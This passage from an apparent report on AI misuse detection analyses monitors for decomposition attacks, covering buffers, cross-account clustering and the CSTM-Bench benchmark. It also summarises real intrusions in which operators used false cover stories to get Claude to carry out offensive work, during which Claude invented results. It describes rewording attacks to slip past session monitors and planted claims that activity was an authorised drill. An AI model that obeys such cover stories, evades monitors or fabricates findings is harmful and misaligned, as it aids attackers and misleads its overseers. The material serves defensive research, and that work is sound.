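A simple calculation shows how a window and a buffer cope with growing traffic. Suppose ten requests in a user's history belong to an attack, spread evenly through it, and the provider can keep 30 requests. Suppose also that the filter that scores requests has an AUC of 0.76, which is what Brown and colleagues got on decomposed requests after fine-tuning, and that its scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. On average, this many of the ten attack requests would still be in the record:

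| Requests in the history | Window of the last 30 | Buffer of the 30 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.075 | 0.75 |

The buffer does much better than the window, but in a history of 4,000 requests it still keeps less than one attack request on average. A better filter would help, although an attacker who splits up a task to avoid detection is trying to make every piece score low.

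Another approach is to keep the whole history and search it whenever a new request arrives, as the detector in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* does. Ordinary similarity search would miss many steps, because someone building a robot might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The paper trains a small search model to match requests by goal instead. On goals not seen in training, it found related requests better than much larger general-purpose models did. This kind of search can recover a step that looked harmless when it arrived, but only if the provider has kept the text.

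Providers shouldn't automatically discard exchanges that contain a refusal, because a partial refusal can still leave the user with something useful. In the same paper, eight models were given 600 harmful goals, each split into five questions. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and partly refused another 19.2%, but its combined answers still compared well with other models' in how much they would help an attacker.

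### A buffer of suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues tested a buffer on simulated users. Each user was either harmless or harmful and had a history of between 10 and 400 requests, and a harmful user's history mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. The test worked like this:

1. The fine-tuned Llama Guard filter scored each request by itself.
2. The buffer kept the 30 requests with the highest scores, or all of them if there were fewer than 30.
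3. A second model read the buffer, from most to least suspicious, and labelled the user harmful or harmless.

In a real system, the provider would repeat this at each new request and refuse further requests from anyone the judge labelled harmful.

The result depended heavily on the judge. When the fine-tuned Llama Guard filter also acted as the judge, its AUC rose from 0.76 on single requests to 0.79 on users. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Judging a user from up to 30 requests should be easier than judging one request, so Llama Guard's small gain suggests that it could not combine evidence from several requests. The larger model was much better at finding what the requests had in common.

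Diluting an attack with harmless requests still caused trouble. Brown and colleagues found that it could raise false positives substantially for every judge they tried. They also report precision with each detector set to catch 90% of attacks. When a tenth of an attacker's requests were harmful, precision was 16% for a filter that judged single requests and 19% for the buffer. When only one request in 4,000 was harmful, the filter's precision fell to almost zero, while the buffer's was 17%. (A column labelled as the false-positive rate appears to show the share of flags that were wrong, because it and the precision add up to 1 in every row.)

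The buffer's steady precision in those figures may mostly reflect the proportion of harmful users in the test, rather than resistance to dilution. At least four in five of its flags were wrong even with little dilution. If the histories were no longer than 400 requests, as in the main test, an attacker who made one harmful request in 4,000 would have less than a 10% chance of having even one in his history. A detector could then catch 90% of such attackers only by flagging nearly everyone, so its precision would be close to the proportion of harmful users.

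### CSTM-Bench

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* compares a buffer with a full log on the CSTM-Bench benchmark. In each scenario, an agent has a defined job, such as customer support or code review, and a written policy on what it may do. The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, 14 scenarios of ordinary work, and 14 of harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request.

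The benchmark has two versions, or splits. The dilution split surrounds the attack sessions with harmless ones, but every attack contains at least one session that looks suspicious by itself. For the cross-session split, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the suspicious sessions to try to get them past a judge that read one session at a time. The model had up to six attempts per session, had to preserve concrete details such as file names and web addresses, and succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions. According to the results tables, 12 of the 26 attacks then had no flagged sessions, although one passage in the paper gives the number as 14.

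The paper tested three monitors, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| What the monitor reads | Attacks caught, dilution split | Attacks caught, cross-session split | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of up to 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

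After the rewording, the session judge and the full-log monitor each caught a little over half as many attacks as before, while the buffer caught about three quarters as many.

Even the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's input limit, but the full-log monitor still missed six attacks that the session judge caught. This was probably because a few suspicious sessions were hard to notice among many that looked like authorised work. The full-log monitor also caught five attacks that could not be detected from any single session. Together, the three monitors caught 21 of the 26 reworded attacks, so running several could be worthwhile if the provider can tolerate their combined false alarms.

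The buffer's advantage seems to come from how it selects messages. A language model first writes sentences that the agent's policy would allow. The system converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far each new message lies from the allowed sentences. If x is the message's embedding, its weight is

w(x) = max(0, ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) − τ).

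Here μ is the average embedding of the allowed sentences, Σ describes how the embeddings vary, and τ is a threshold based on the distance within which 90% of them fall. The system leaves messages with zero weight out of the buffer. If the buffer exceeds 50 entries, it merges similar ones.

The selection therefore favours messages that are unusual for the agent's job, whether or not they look harmful. This makes sense for a customer-support agent, which has few legitimate reasons to handle passwords. It would probably be less useful for a general chatbot, whose users can reasonably ask about almost anything.

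The test also provides little evidence about how large a buffer needs to be. The attack scenarios contained 22 to 40 messages, so a buffer with 50 places never had to merge or discard an entry for lack of space. The results are evidence that removing routine messages helps the judge, but they don't show that 50 places would be enough for months of traffic. The monitor with the buffer also had its own prompt, which may explain some of its advantage.

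The sample is small. For the cross-session split, standard 95% confidence intervals for recall are 54% to 86% with the buffer and 32% to 68% with the full log. Azarafrooz, the paper's only author, acknowledges that such intervals overlap and that Claude models served as all the monitors and reworded the attacks. He works at Intrinsec AI, which publishes a security plugin with a similar design, so an independent test on other models would be valuable.

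CSTM-Bench also covers the risk that stored conversations contain instructions for the monitor reading them. Some of its attacks end with a session in which the attacker claims that the earlier activity was an authorised drill. If a monitor withdraws its alert in response, the benchmark counts the attack as missed. This is the right rule, because a monitor can't verify such a claim from the conversation alone.

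### Repeated traffic

An attacker can fill a user's history with copies of his own messages as well as with harmless ones. Isak and Dressman tested this on a random sample of 100 attacks by repeating the messages from one attack session. They compared Magnet with the 20-message compressed history from their main test. The table shows the recall of each:

| Copies of the session's messages | Compressed history | Magnet |
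|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Isak and Dressman conclude that the compressed history is vulnerable to duplication, emphasising its fall from 59% to 43%, but it fell clearly behind Magnet only at 20 copies. It matched Magnet at 5 copies, was only a point behind at 10 and was nine points ahead at 15. This makes sense because the history has 20 places, which 20 copies of a single high-scoring message could fill.

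The smaller differences are probably noise. Repeating a session can't change a correct inventory, yet Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%, perhaps because the model sometimes marked the same session differently. The compressed history's results changed about as much with up to fifteen copies, so those changes don't show that a few copies helped or hurt it.

A provider could fix much of the problem by removing duplicates before filling the history. The buffer in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* merges the most similar entries when it is full, so identical messages would become one entry instead of pushing out other evidence. The version that Isak and Dressman describe only keeps the 20 highest-scoring messages, so their result is better evidence against that shortcut than against compressed histories in general.

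### Linking accounts

All of these records start over if an attacker opens a new account that the provider doesn't link to the old one. Suppose a phishing attacker uses one account to find targets (R) and write the message (M), and another to prepare a malicious attachment (A). The first account's inventory contains two-thirds of {R, M, A} and the second's contains one-third, so neither shows a complete attack.

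Isak and Dressman tested Magnet only on attackers who kept the same user ID. They suggest future systems could link accounts through payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens or IP addresses. A device fingerprint is a set of technical details, such as browser and screen settings, that helps recognise a computer. An IP address identifies an internet connection, which may serve one person or a whole university.

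Linking accounts too readily can be worse than missing a link. Using the rates from the earlier example of weighted steps, and assuming the steps are independent, a harmless user has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of obtaining everything needed for the phishing campaign. If a provider treats 100 harmless people in an office as one user because they share an IP address, the chance that their combined inventory contains a complete attack is about 89%.

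The provider should therefore treat a shared address as a weak reason to compare accounts, and keep their inventories separate unless it has better evidence. A shared payment card is stronger evidence of a common user, but families and companies share cards too. Even without linking accounts, an inventory can mix several people's activity if colleagues share one account.

Brown and colleagues make a reasonable case for monitoring individual accounts even though attackers can switch between them. Each new account takes time and may require a new payment method or identity check, and frequent switching can look unusual. They suggest that providers could eventually benefit from the identity checks that banks already perform on their customers. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved. The case shows that banning accounts can help,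 but Anthropic did not say how the attackers had divided their work among the accounts.

Stronger identity checks would make disposable accounts harder to obtain, but many honest users would have to give up some privacy or lose access.

### Finding related requests across accounts

A provider can also look for related requests without deciding who sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, propose a monitor that groups similar activity from all accounts. For each new request, it does the following:

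1. An ordinary monitor gives the request, together with the agent's current context, a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the same text into an embedding and compares it with the centre of each existing group.
3. The request joins the nearest group if it is similar enough, or starts a new one.
4. If the request is fairly suspicious, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious activity, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier entries in the group. It then allows or refuses the request.

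Comparing a request with group centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The slower check in step 4 also runs only occasionally, so the system added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which one model split difficult cybersecurity exercises into ordinary-looking engineering tasks for agents on separate accounts. They hid 50 of these attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. The monitor detected attacks up to 31% earlier than one that judged each conversation separately. During two months of attempts to defeat it, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar versions on different accounts.

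The monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, which is a concern for large providers, whose harmless traffic could outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to 1. The harmless conversations also came from coding and web agents, so the results may not show how often the monitor would interrupt professional security testers.

The method relies on the pieces of an attack resembling one another. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues argue that the pieces share subtle features because they come from the same goal, which may well be true in cybersecurity. The steps of other projects could have less in common, and the search model in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* is meant to solve this problem.

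Similar requests don't have to come from the same person. Students working on the same assignment would form a group, and so would people following a popular tutorial. Sun and colleagues' pooled inventory had a similar problem. A group can justify a closer look at a request, but the provider would need more evidence to treat its members as a team.

### Retention and privacy

A provider that keeps evidence longer can detect slower attacks. If it deletes old conversations and everything derived from them, steps separated by more than the retention period never appear in the same record. But if it keeps evidence indefinitely, a leak would expose more about each user, and false marks would have more time to accumulate.

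The choice of record affects what a leak would reveal. A full log contains everything a user has said. A buffer contains much less text, but it keeps the requests that looked worst without the conversations that might explain them, so it could easily include a novelist's questions about poison. An inventory can be kept without any text, but a mark indicating that someone obtained part of a weapon is still sensitive, especially if it is wrong.

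Deleting the text also makes mistakes harder to correct. A reviewer who sees only a 1 beside "find targets" can't tell whether the model misread a salesman's request. Nor can the provider check old sessions for a step that experts add to the list later. A sensible compromise would be to keep the passage that supports each mark for a limited time, restrict who can read it, and then delete the passage and the mark together.

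Searching across accounts creates another privacy problem. In the monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues propose, a model may read excerpts from several people's work to judge one person's request. If it refuses the request, the provider can't fully explain why without revealing something about the others.

### Work spread over several providers

Even perfect account linking covers only one provider's traffic. A user could get help with R and M from one company and A from another, and neither would see a complete attack. Isak and Dressman used models from a single family in each attack, but expect attacks that combine families to succeed more often. They therefore want monitoring that does not depend on who supplies the model.

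Companies and universities that buy access to several models could catch some attacks split across those models by monitoring their members' use of all of them. To catch such attacks by the general public, providers would have to exchange information. They would need a common way to identify users, compatible lists of steps, and a rule for when suspicion justifies telling a competitor about a customer. A single step usually has legitimate uses too, so sharing early enough to catch a split attack would mean passing on information about many people who had done nothing wrong.

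## Cyber misuse and the stages of an intrusion

Step models can draw on more information in cybersecurity than in most fields, because defenders have already documented the stages of an intrusion and an AI agent's provider can observe the agent carrying them out. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has described several real intrusions from a provider's perspective.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

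In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese state-sponsored and calls it GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

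The group ran decomposition attacks and automated the decomposition. It connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and had Claude divide each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. Other instances of Claude carried out the tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences. Software around the model tracked each attack across sessions and managed the move between phases.

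| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Very little | Chose the targets and persuaded Claude that the work was defensive |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Very little |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Found flaws, then wrote and tested attack code | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Using stolen logins | Collected login details and used them to reach other systems | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to sensitive systems |
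| Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Recorded systems, logins and progress | Nothing reported |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but doesn't explain how it measured this. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. People accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time in these examples, so either the estimate includes other work, such as choosing targets, or it measures something other than time. The estimate is also weak evidence of who was in control, since the operators still made the most important decisions.

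Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned how autonomous the campaign had been and complained that the report gave them too little to check. The report names no victims and lists none of the internet addresses or malicious files that other defenders could have searched for.

Anthropic reports that during the operation Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. A monitor should also check an agent's claims. If an agent reports that it has stolen a password, a step inventory should count that step only when a tool's output confirms it.

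The operators' cover story worked for a while, but Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second. This supports the idea of accumulating evidence over time, but Anthropic does not say which signal led to the detection or how many intrusions had already succeeded by then. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

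Anthropic could see the group's requests, Claude's actions and the tools' results. It had to infer much of the rest, including who sponsored the group and what happened outside Claude. For example, it says only that evidence "suggests" the group passed its access to other teams. It also cannot see other companies' traffic, so it is inferring when it says that attackers probably use those companies' models in the same way.

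### Three cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows three of them.

| Case | Stages seen | The human's part | Time taken | What Anthropic says about detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006: espionage against Ukrainian and European governments | Reconnaissance, phishing, break-ins, data theft and keeping access | Chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions | No total given; several days studying a stolen drone system | Disrupted the activity, but names no signal |
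| GTG-50014: extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | Collecting exposed logins, expanding access, bulk theft and extortion | Set general goals and made money from the results | About 3 hours from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems; about 34 hours to copy tokens from more than 40 organisations in another case | Detected and banned accounts, but names no signal |
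| GTG-50029: a lone activist's attacks on European political organisations | Reconnaissance, break-ins, keeping access, data theft and publication | Built tools with Claude and gave tasks to its agents | About a month | Disrupted the activity, but names no signal |

The attackers stole data in all three cases. Anthropic does not say which requests first looked suspicious or how far each attack had progressed at that point, so we can't tell from these cases whether a step detector would have stopped the attackers sooner. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample of the misuse it catches, and they can't include misuse it missed.

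Some details have outside support. Microsoft had already described the method that GTG-20006 used against hotel Wi-Fi guests in a July 2026 report. Other details come from the attackers themselves, such as the extortionists' claim that they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes. Anthropic judged that campaigns like these would have required many skilled people a year earlier, but it did not measure this uplift by comparing attackers with and without the model, as Brown and colleagues did in their tests.

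Two of the cases did not follow the kill chain's fixed order. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with working logins, and GTG-20006's agents went back to earlier stages to rebuild their malware and prepare it for use again after security products detected it. A step inventory can handle both patterns.

Stolen API keys are harder to deal with. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model and identifies the account to bill. The activist used only other people's keys, and one ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. A monitor that keeps an inventory for each account would record the attacker's steps under the victim's account, mixed in with the victim's ordinary traffic. Banning the account would stop the attacker from using that key but also cut off an innocent customer. The monitor would work better if it grouped activity by the system under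 attack as well as by account.

### Which stages mark the most dangerous users

Individual cases don't show which stages are common. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observations to ATT&CK techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

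Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69% developed tools, mainly malware, and 84% used the model for defence evasion. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement between machines. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk.

The number of techniques was a much poorer guide to the risk score, with a correlation of 0.27, and accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 after using 30 techniques, but several low-risk users had used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because it used an agent to link the stages and decide what to do next. Anthropic is developing signals for this kind of autonomous work, which ATT&CK does not yet cover.

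Scoring users against an attack tree would solve only part of this problem. It would show whether a user's techniques complete a route, but not whether the user asked an agent for advice at each step or had the agent carry out the whole route by itself.

The link between lateral movement and risk is partly circular, because the risk score includes the model's contribution and the impact of the attack, and work inside a victim's network is likely to raise both. The study included no harmless accounts, so it can't show how rare each technique is among legitimate users. A detector that flagged accounts only after lateral movement would have missed 93.5% of these accounts.

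### Where AI cuts an attacker's costs

A provider can also decide what to monitor by asking where its model would help an attacker most. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, developed a method for this at Google DeepMind:

1. Collect representative attack chains. The researchers derived seven types, including phishing and malware, from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
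2. Find each chain's bottlenecks, which are the stages that demand the most time, skill or money. They used incident records and experts' estimates.
3. Test whether a model can do the work at those stages.
4. Estimate how much the model would reduce the attacker's costs.

To see why bottlenecks matter, suppose an attacker needs 10 hours to research a company and 200 hours to find a way in. A model that did all the research would save 10 hours, while one that did only a quarter of the work of finding a way in would save 50. A test that measured only the share of each task the model could complete would make the research look more important.

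Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 security challenges. It solved 11, including only 1 of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% on tests of operational security, such as avoiding detection, but 6.25% on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. These results are now out of date, and a limit of 30 commands per challenge left little room for a long attack. Success rates also don't measure how much time or money an attacker would save. The method is still useful because a provider can repeat it with each new model and move its monitoring as the bottlenecks change.

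The paper also gives examples of misuse from the records of a second provider, Google, including research on published software flaws, help with malicious scripts and advice on individual commands. Most involve isolated pieces of research or coding, whereas GTG-1002 had an agent carry out one stage of an intrusion after another.

### How far a model gets alone

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how much of an intrusion a model can complete without help. It built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps are grouped into nine milestones and lead to the theft of data from a protected database.

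In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven that failed averaged about 18. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The models started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and were not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows how well a model can link the later stages of an intrusion, but not whether it can get in or stay hidden.

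Open-weight models are close behind. On the same range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. Providers can't monitor a model that runs on an attacker's own machine, so their records may be missing long stretches of an intrusion.

AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, there was no human security team, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results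 "a floor, not a ceiling". However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a caution from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

In Zero Energy, the models found routes that its designers had not planned, so a detector whose steps describe known methods could miss a similar attack. A detector would be more reliable if its steps described results, such as gaining administrator access to someone else's system, because an attacker often needs the same result whichever method they use. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* takes a similar approach to testing agents, using attack trees that record what each step depends on and allow for branches.

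A provider can't count on victims to notice the attacks that the provider misses. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents often triggered decoys and left warning signs, which gives defenders a chance to catch them. But when AISI had agents test its own cloud systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity.

### Choosing the stages to watch

This evidence suggests that a monitor should treat the stages differently. Most of the banned users wanted help with preparation, but many of those requests are dual-use, so a monitor should usually record them and wait for more evidence. It should not wait when a request is for a clearly malicious product, such as ransomware, or concerns a bottleneck where the model would save an attacker a great deal of work, because waiting could give the attacker the help they need most.

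Activity inside somebody else's network deserves an immediate check. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a single token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a reviewer who read flags once a day would probably have seen that case too late. The same reviewer would have had at least one chance to interrupt the 34-hour theft.

The provider could reduce the computation these checks need by saving the most thorough one for the points where the attackers in GTG-1002 stopped to review and approve the work. A small monitor could follow the agent continuously, and a more capable one could read the full record when the agent was about to exploit a weakness, use stolen logins or copy data out. The provider should trigger the fuller check from the agent's actions, because a more autonomous attack may never pause for a person's approval.

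### Telling an intruder from a penetration tester

Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Like intruders, they scan systems, exploit weaknesses, collect logins and move between machines, often with the same tools. GTG-1002, for example, relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools. A detector that identifies intrusion stages perfectly will therefore flag testers too.

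Suppose that 1% of the users who do this kind of work are intruders, and that 95% of intruders and 90% of testers go through the same stages. Seeing those stages raises the probability that a user is an intruder from 1% to just under 1.1%. Suppose also that 40% of intruders prepare stolen records for sale, while 0.1% of testers do anything that looks similar. Seeing that activity would raise the probability from 1% to about 80%, but checking for it would miss the other 60% of intruders. These numbers are invented, but they show why the provider needs evidence about permission and purpose as well as stages.

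| Evidence | How it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user's stated job | It can explain why he is attacking a system | GTG-1002's operators falsely claimed to work for security firms |
| A list of permitted targets | Professional tests have agreed limits | GTG-50020, who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, kept a scope file for each target |
| The account holder's identity | The provider can check his employer | The person using the account may have stolen its key |
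| Ownership of the target | The owner can authorise a test | An intruder may already control the owner's accounts |
| Payment from the target | Companies pay researchers who report flaws | A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected such payments from two companies that he had extorted |
| Handling of data | A tester usually needs only enough to prove that he had access | An intruder may sort and sell the data without using the model |

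A background in security is also weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic says that one member of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, had interned at one security company and was applying for a job at another.

Confirmation from the target's owner is the strongest evidence, as long as the AI company doesn't rely on contact details supplied by the user. Checking a tester's identity also helps, and Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic sends higher-risk dual-use work through a verification programme. But a real tester can still attack a system without permission, so the company would also need to know which systems the owner has agreed to let the tester test, and for how long.

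With that information, a monitor could compare the agent's actions with the permission. Lateral movement within the agreed network would be expected, but moving to another company's server would justify stopping the agent. The move might be an accident, since a client's systems often connect to those of its suppliers, but the provider could prevent further damage without first working out the tester's motives.

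How the user handles data can then help the provider decide what kind of user it is dealing with. A tester may reasonably copy a few records to prove a weakness exists. GTG-50029 copied members' and donors' records, built a search engine for looking people up by name, and hid a backdoor to the victim's systems in its backups. Few testers would have a legitimate reason to do all that. But the provider often sees such evidence after the theft, so it is more useful for confirming an intrusion than for preventing one.

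## Biological misuse and the stages of a weapons project

An AI provider can watch an agent carry out much of a computer intrusion, but it sees far less of a biological weapons project. Public risk assessments often divide such a project into five broad stages:

1. Planning: the attacker chooses an aim and works out what the project requires.
2. Acquisition: he obtains the materials and equipment.
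3. Production: he makes the harmful agent in sufficient quantity.
4. Preparation: he puts it into a usable form.
5. Release: he exposes people to it.

In an attack tree, these stages would sit under an AND node, because the attacker needs all of them. There could be several ways to complete each stage.

### How biology differs from cyber

Most of the work in a biological weapons project is physical, which makes it harder for an AI provider to track than a cyberattack, where the output of an agent's tools shows whether it broke into a server. After a chatbot explains a laboratory task, the provider usually can't tell whether the user tried it, did it correctly or even has a laboratory. A step inventory for biology therefore records the help a user has received, and the user may have achieved much less than that help would allow.

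A biological project also takes months, so a short retention period would leave out more of it than of an intrusion that lasts hours or days.

Few cases are known, so it is hard to estimate how often attackers take each step. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate the risk of attack from models' test results. It has to combine historical cases with expert judgement and forecasts based on comparable events, and it stresses the need for better evidence.

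Legitimate researchers ask most of the questions an attacker would, since the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Some researchers may not know which they are working on. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A monitor that relied on such users' stated intentions would detect nothing wrong, because the users would believe what they said.

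### Why the hardest stages deserve more weight

Suppose an attacker has the following chances of completing each stage, given that he has completed the earlier ones. The numbers are invented. His chance of completing the whole project is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002,

or 1 in 500. The table shows what happens if a model raises his chance at a single stage by 10 percentage points.

| Stage | Chance without help | Chance with help | Chance for the whole project | Largest possible increase |
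|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 2 times |
| Acquisition | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0030 | 5 times |
| Production | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0040 | 10 times |
| Preparation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 2 times |
| Release | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 2.5 times |

Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the total, while raising a 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by only a fifth. The last column shows the effect of making a stage certain to succeed. Perfect help with planning could only double the total, but perfect help with production could multiply it by ten. A monitor should therefore give more weight to requests about the hardest stages, as Rodriguez and colleagues proposed for the bottlenecks in cyberattacks.

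This weight accounts for the greater damage that would result from helping an attacker with a hard step, whereas the rarity weights in a step inventory treat a rare step as evidence that the user may be an attacker. If specialists routinely ask about a difficult stage, a question about it would still deserve a careful check, even though it would be weak evidence of the user's intentions.

The factor by which a model raises the chance of success at a stage is a better measure of its help than the stage's difficulty, because a stage can be hard for reasons that a chatbot does little to fix. If a model doubled the chance of good planning but left the chance of successful production unchanged, its help with planning would matter more, even if production were harder.

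### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The calculation should use the chance of completing each stage among people who completed the earlier ones. Multiplying each stage's overall success rate treats the stages as independent, but someone skilled enough to complete one difficult stage is likely to be better at the others too. Suppose half of all attackers can complete preparation and one in ten can complete production, and everyone who can complete production can also complete preparation. The chance of completing both is then 0.1 instead of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which doubles the chance of completing the project to 0.004.

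Attackers can also try again. With five independent attempts at production, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, which raises the total to about 0.008. Help that doubled each attempt's chance of success would then raise the total by about 64%, instead of the 100% it would add with a single attempt, because repeated attempts had already made up for some of the difficulty. Real attempts are probably not independent, since someone who has misunderstood a task may fail the same way every time. Each attempt also costs money and risks discovery.

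Finally, an attacker may have more than one route. He might get the result of a difficult stage from someone else, or choose a less ambitious project that avoids that stage. A monitor that gave nearly all its weight to production could then miss him. The designer should calculate the chances along each route and update the weights when a new model makes another route easier.

The figure of 1 in 500 was never meant as a forecast, and these objections make it useless as one. The argument for giving hard stages more weight still holds, as long as the designer doesn't ignore the other stages.

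### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on how much chatbots help beginners with the physical work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together modelled a workflow with both legitimate and harmful uses, and nobody taught them how.

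Half the participants could use the internet but not language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models greatly reducing the success rate, not changing it, or more than doubling it.

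The trial had little statistical power because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

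Participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better on the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed technical choices. A step inventory that marked those answers as completed steps would have overstated how much the models helped participants.

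The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It therefore tested parts of the production stage under favourable conditions and provides almost no evidence about the other stages. It also tested novices, so it can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

### What developers say about newer models

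The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and researchers do not seem to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. The main public statements about the 2026 models are in their developers' system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safeguards.

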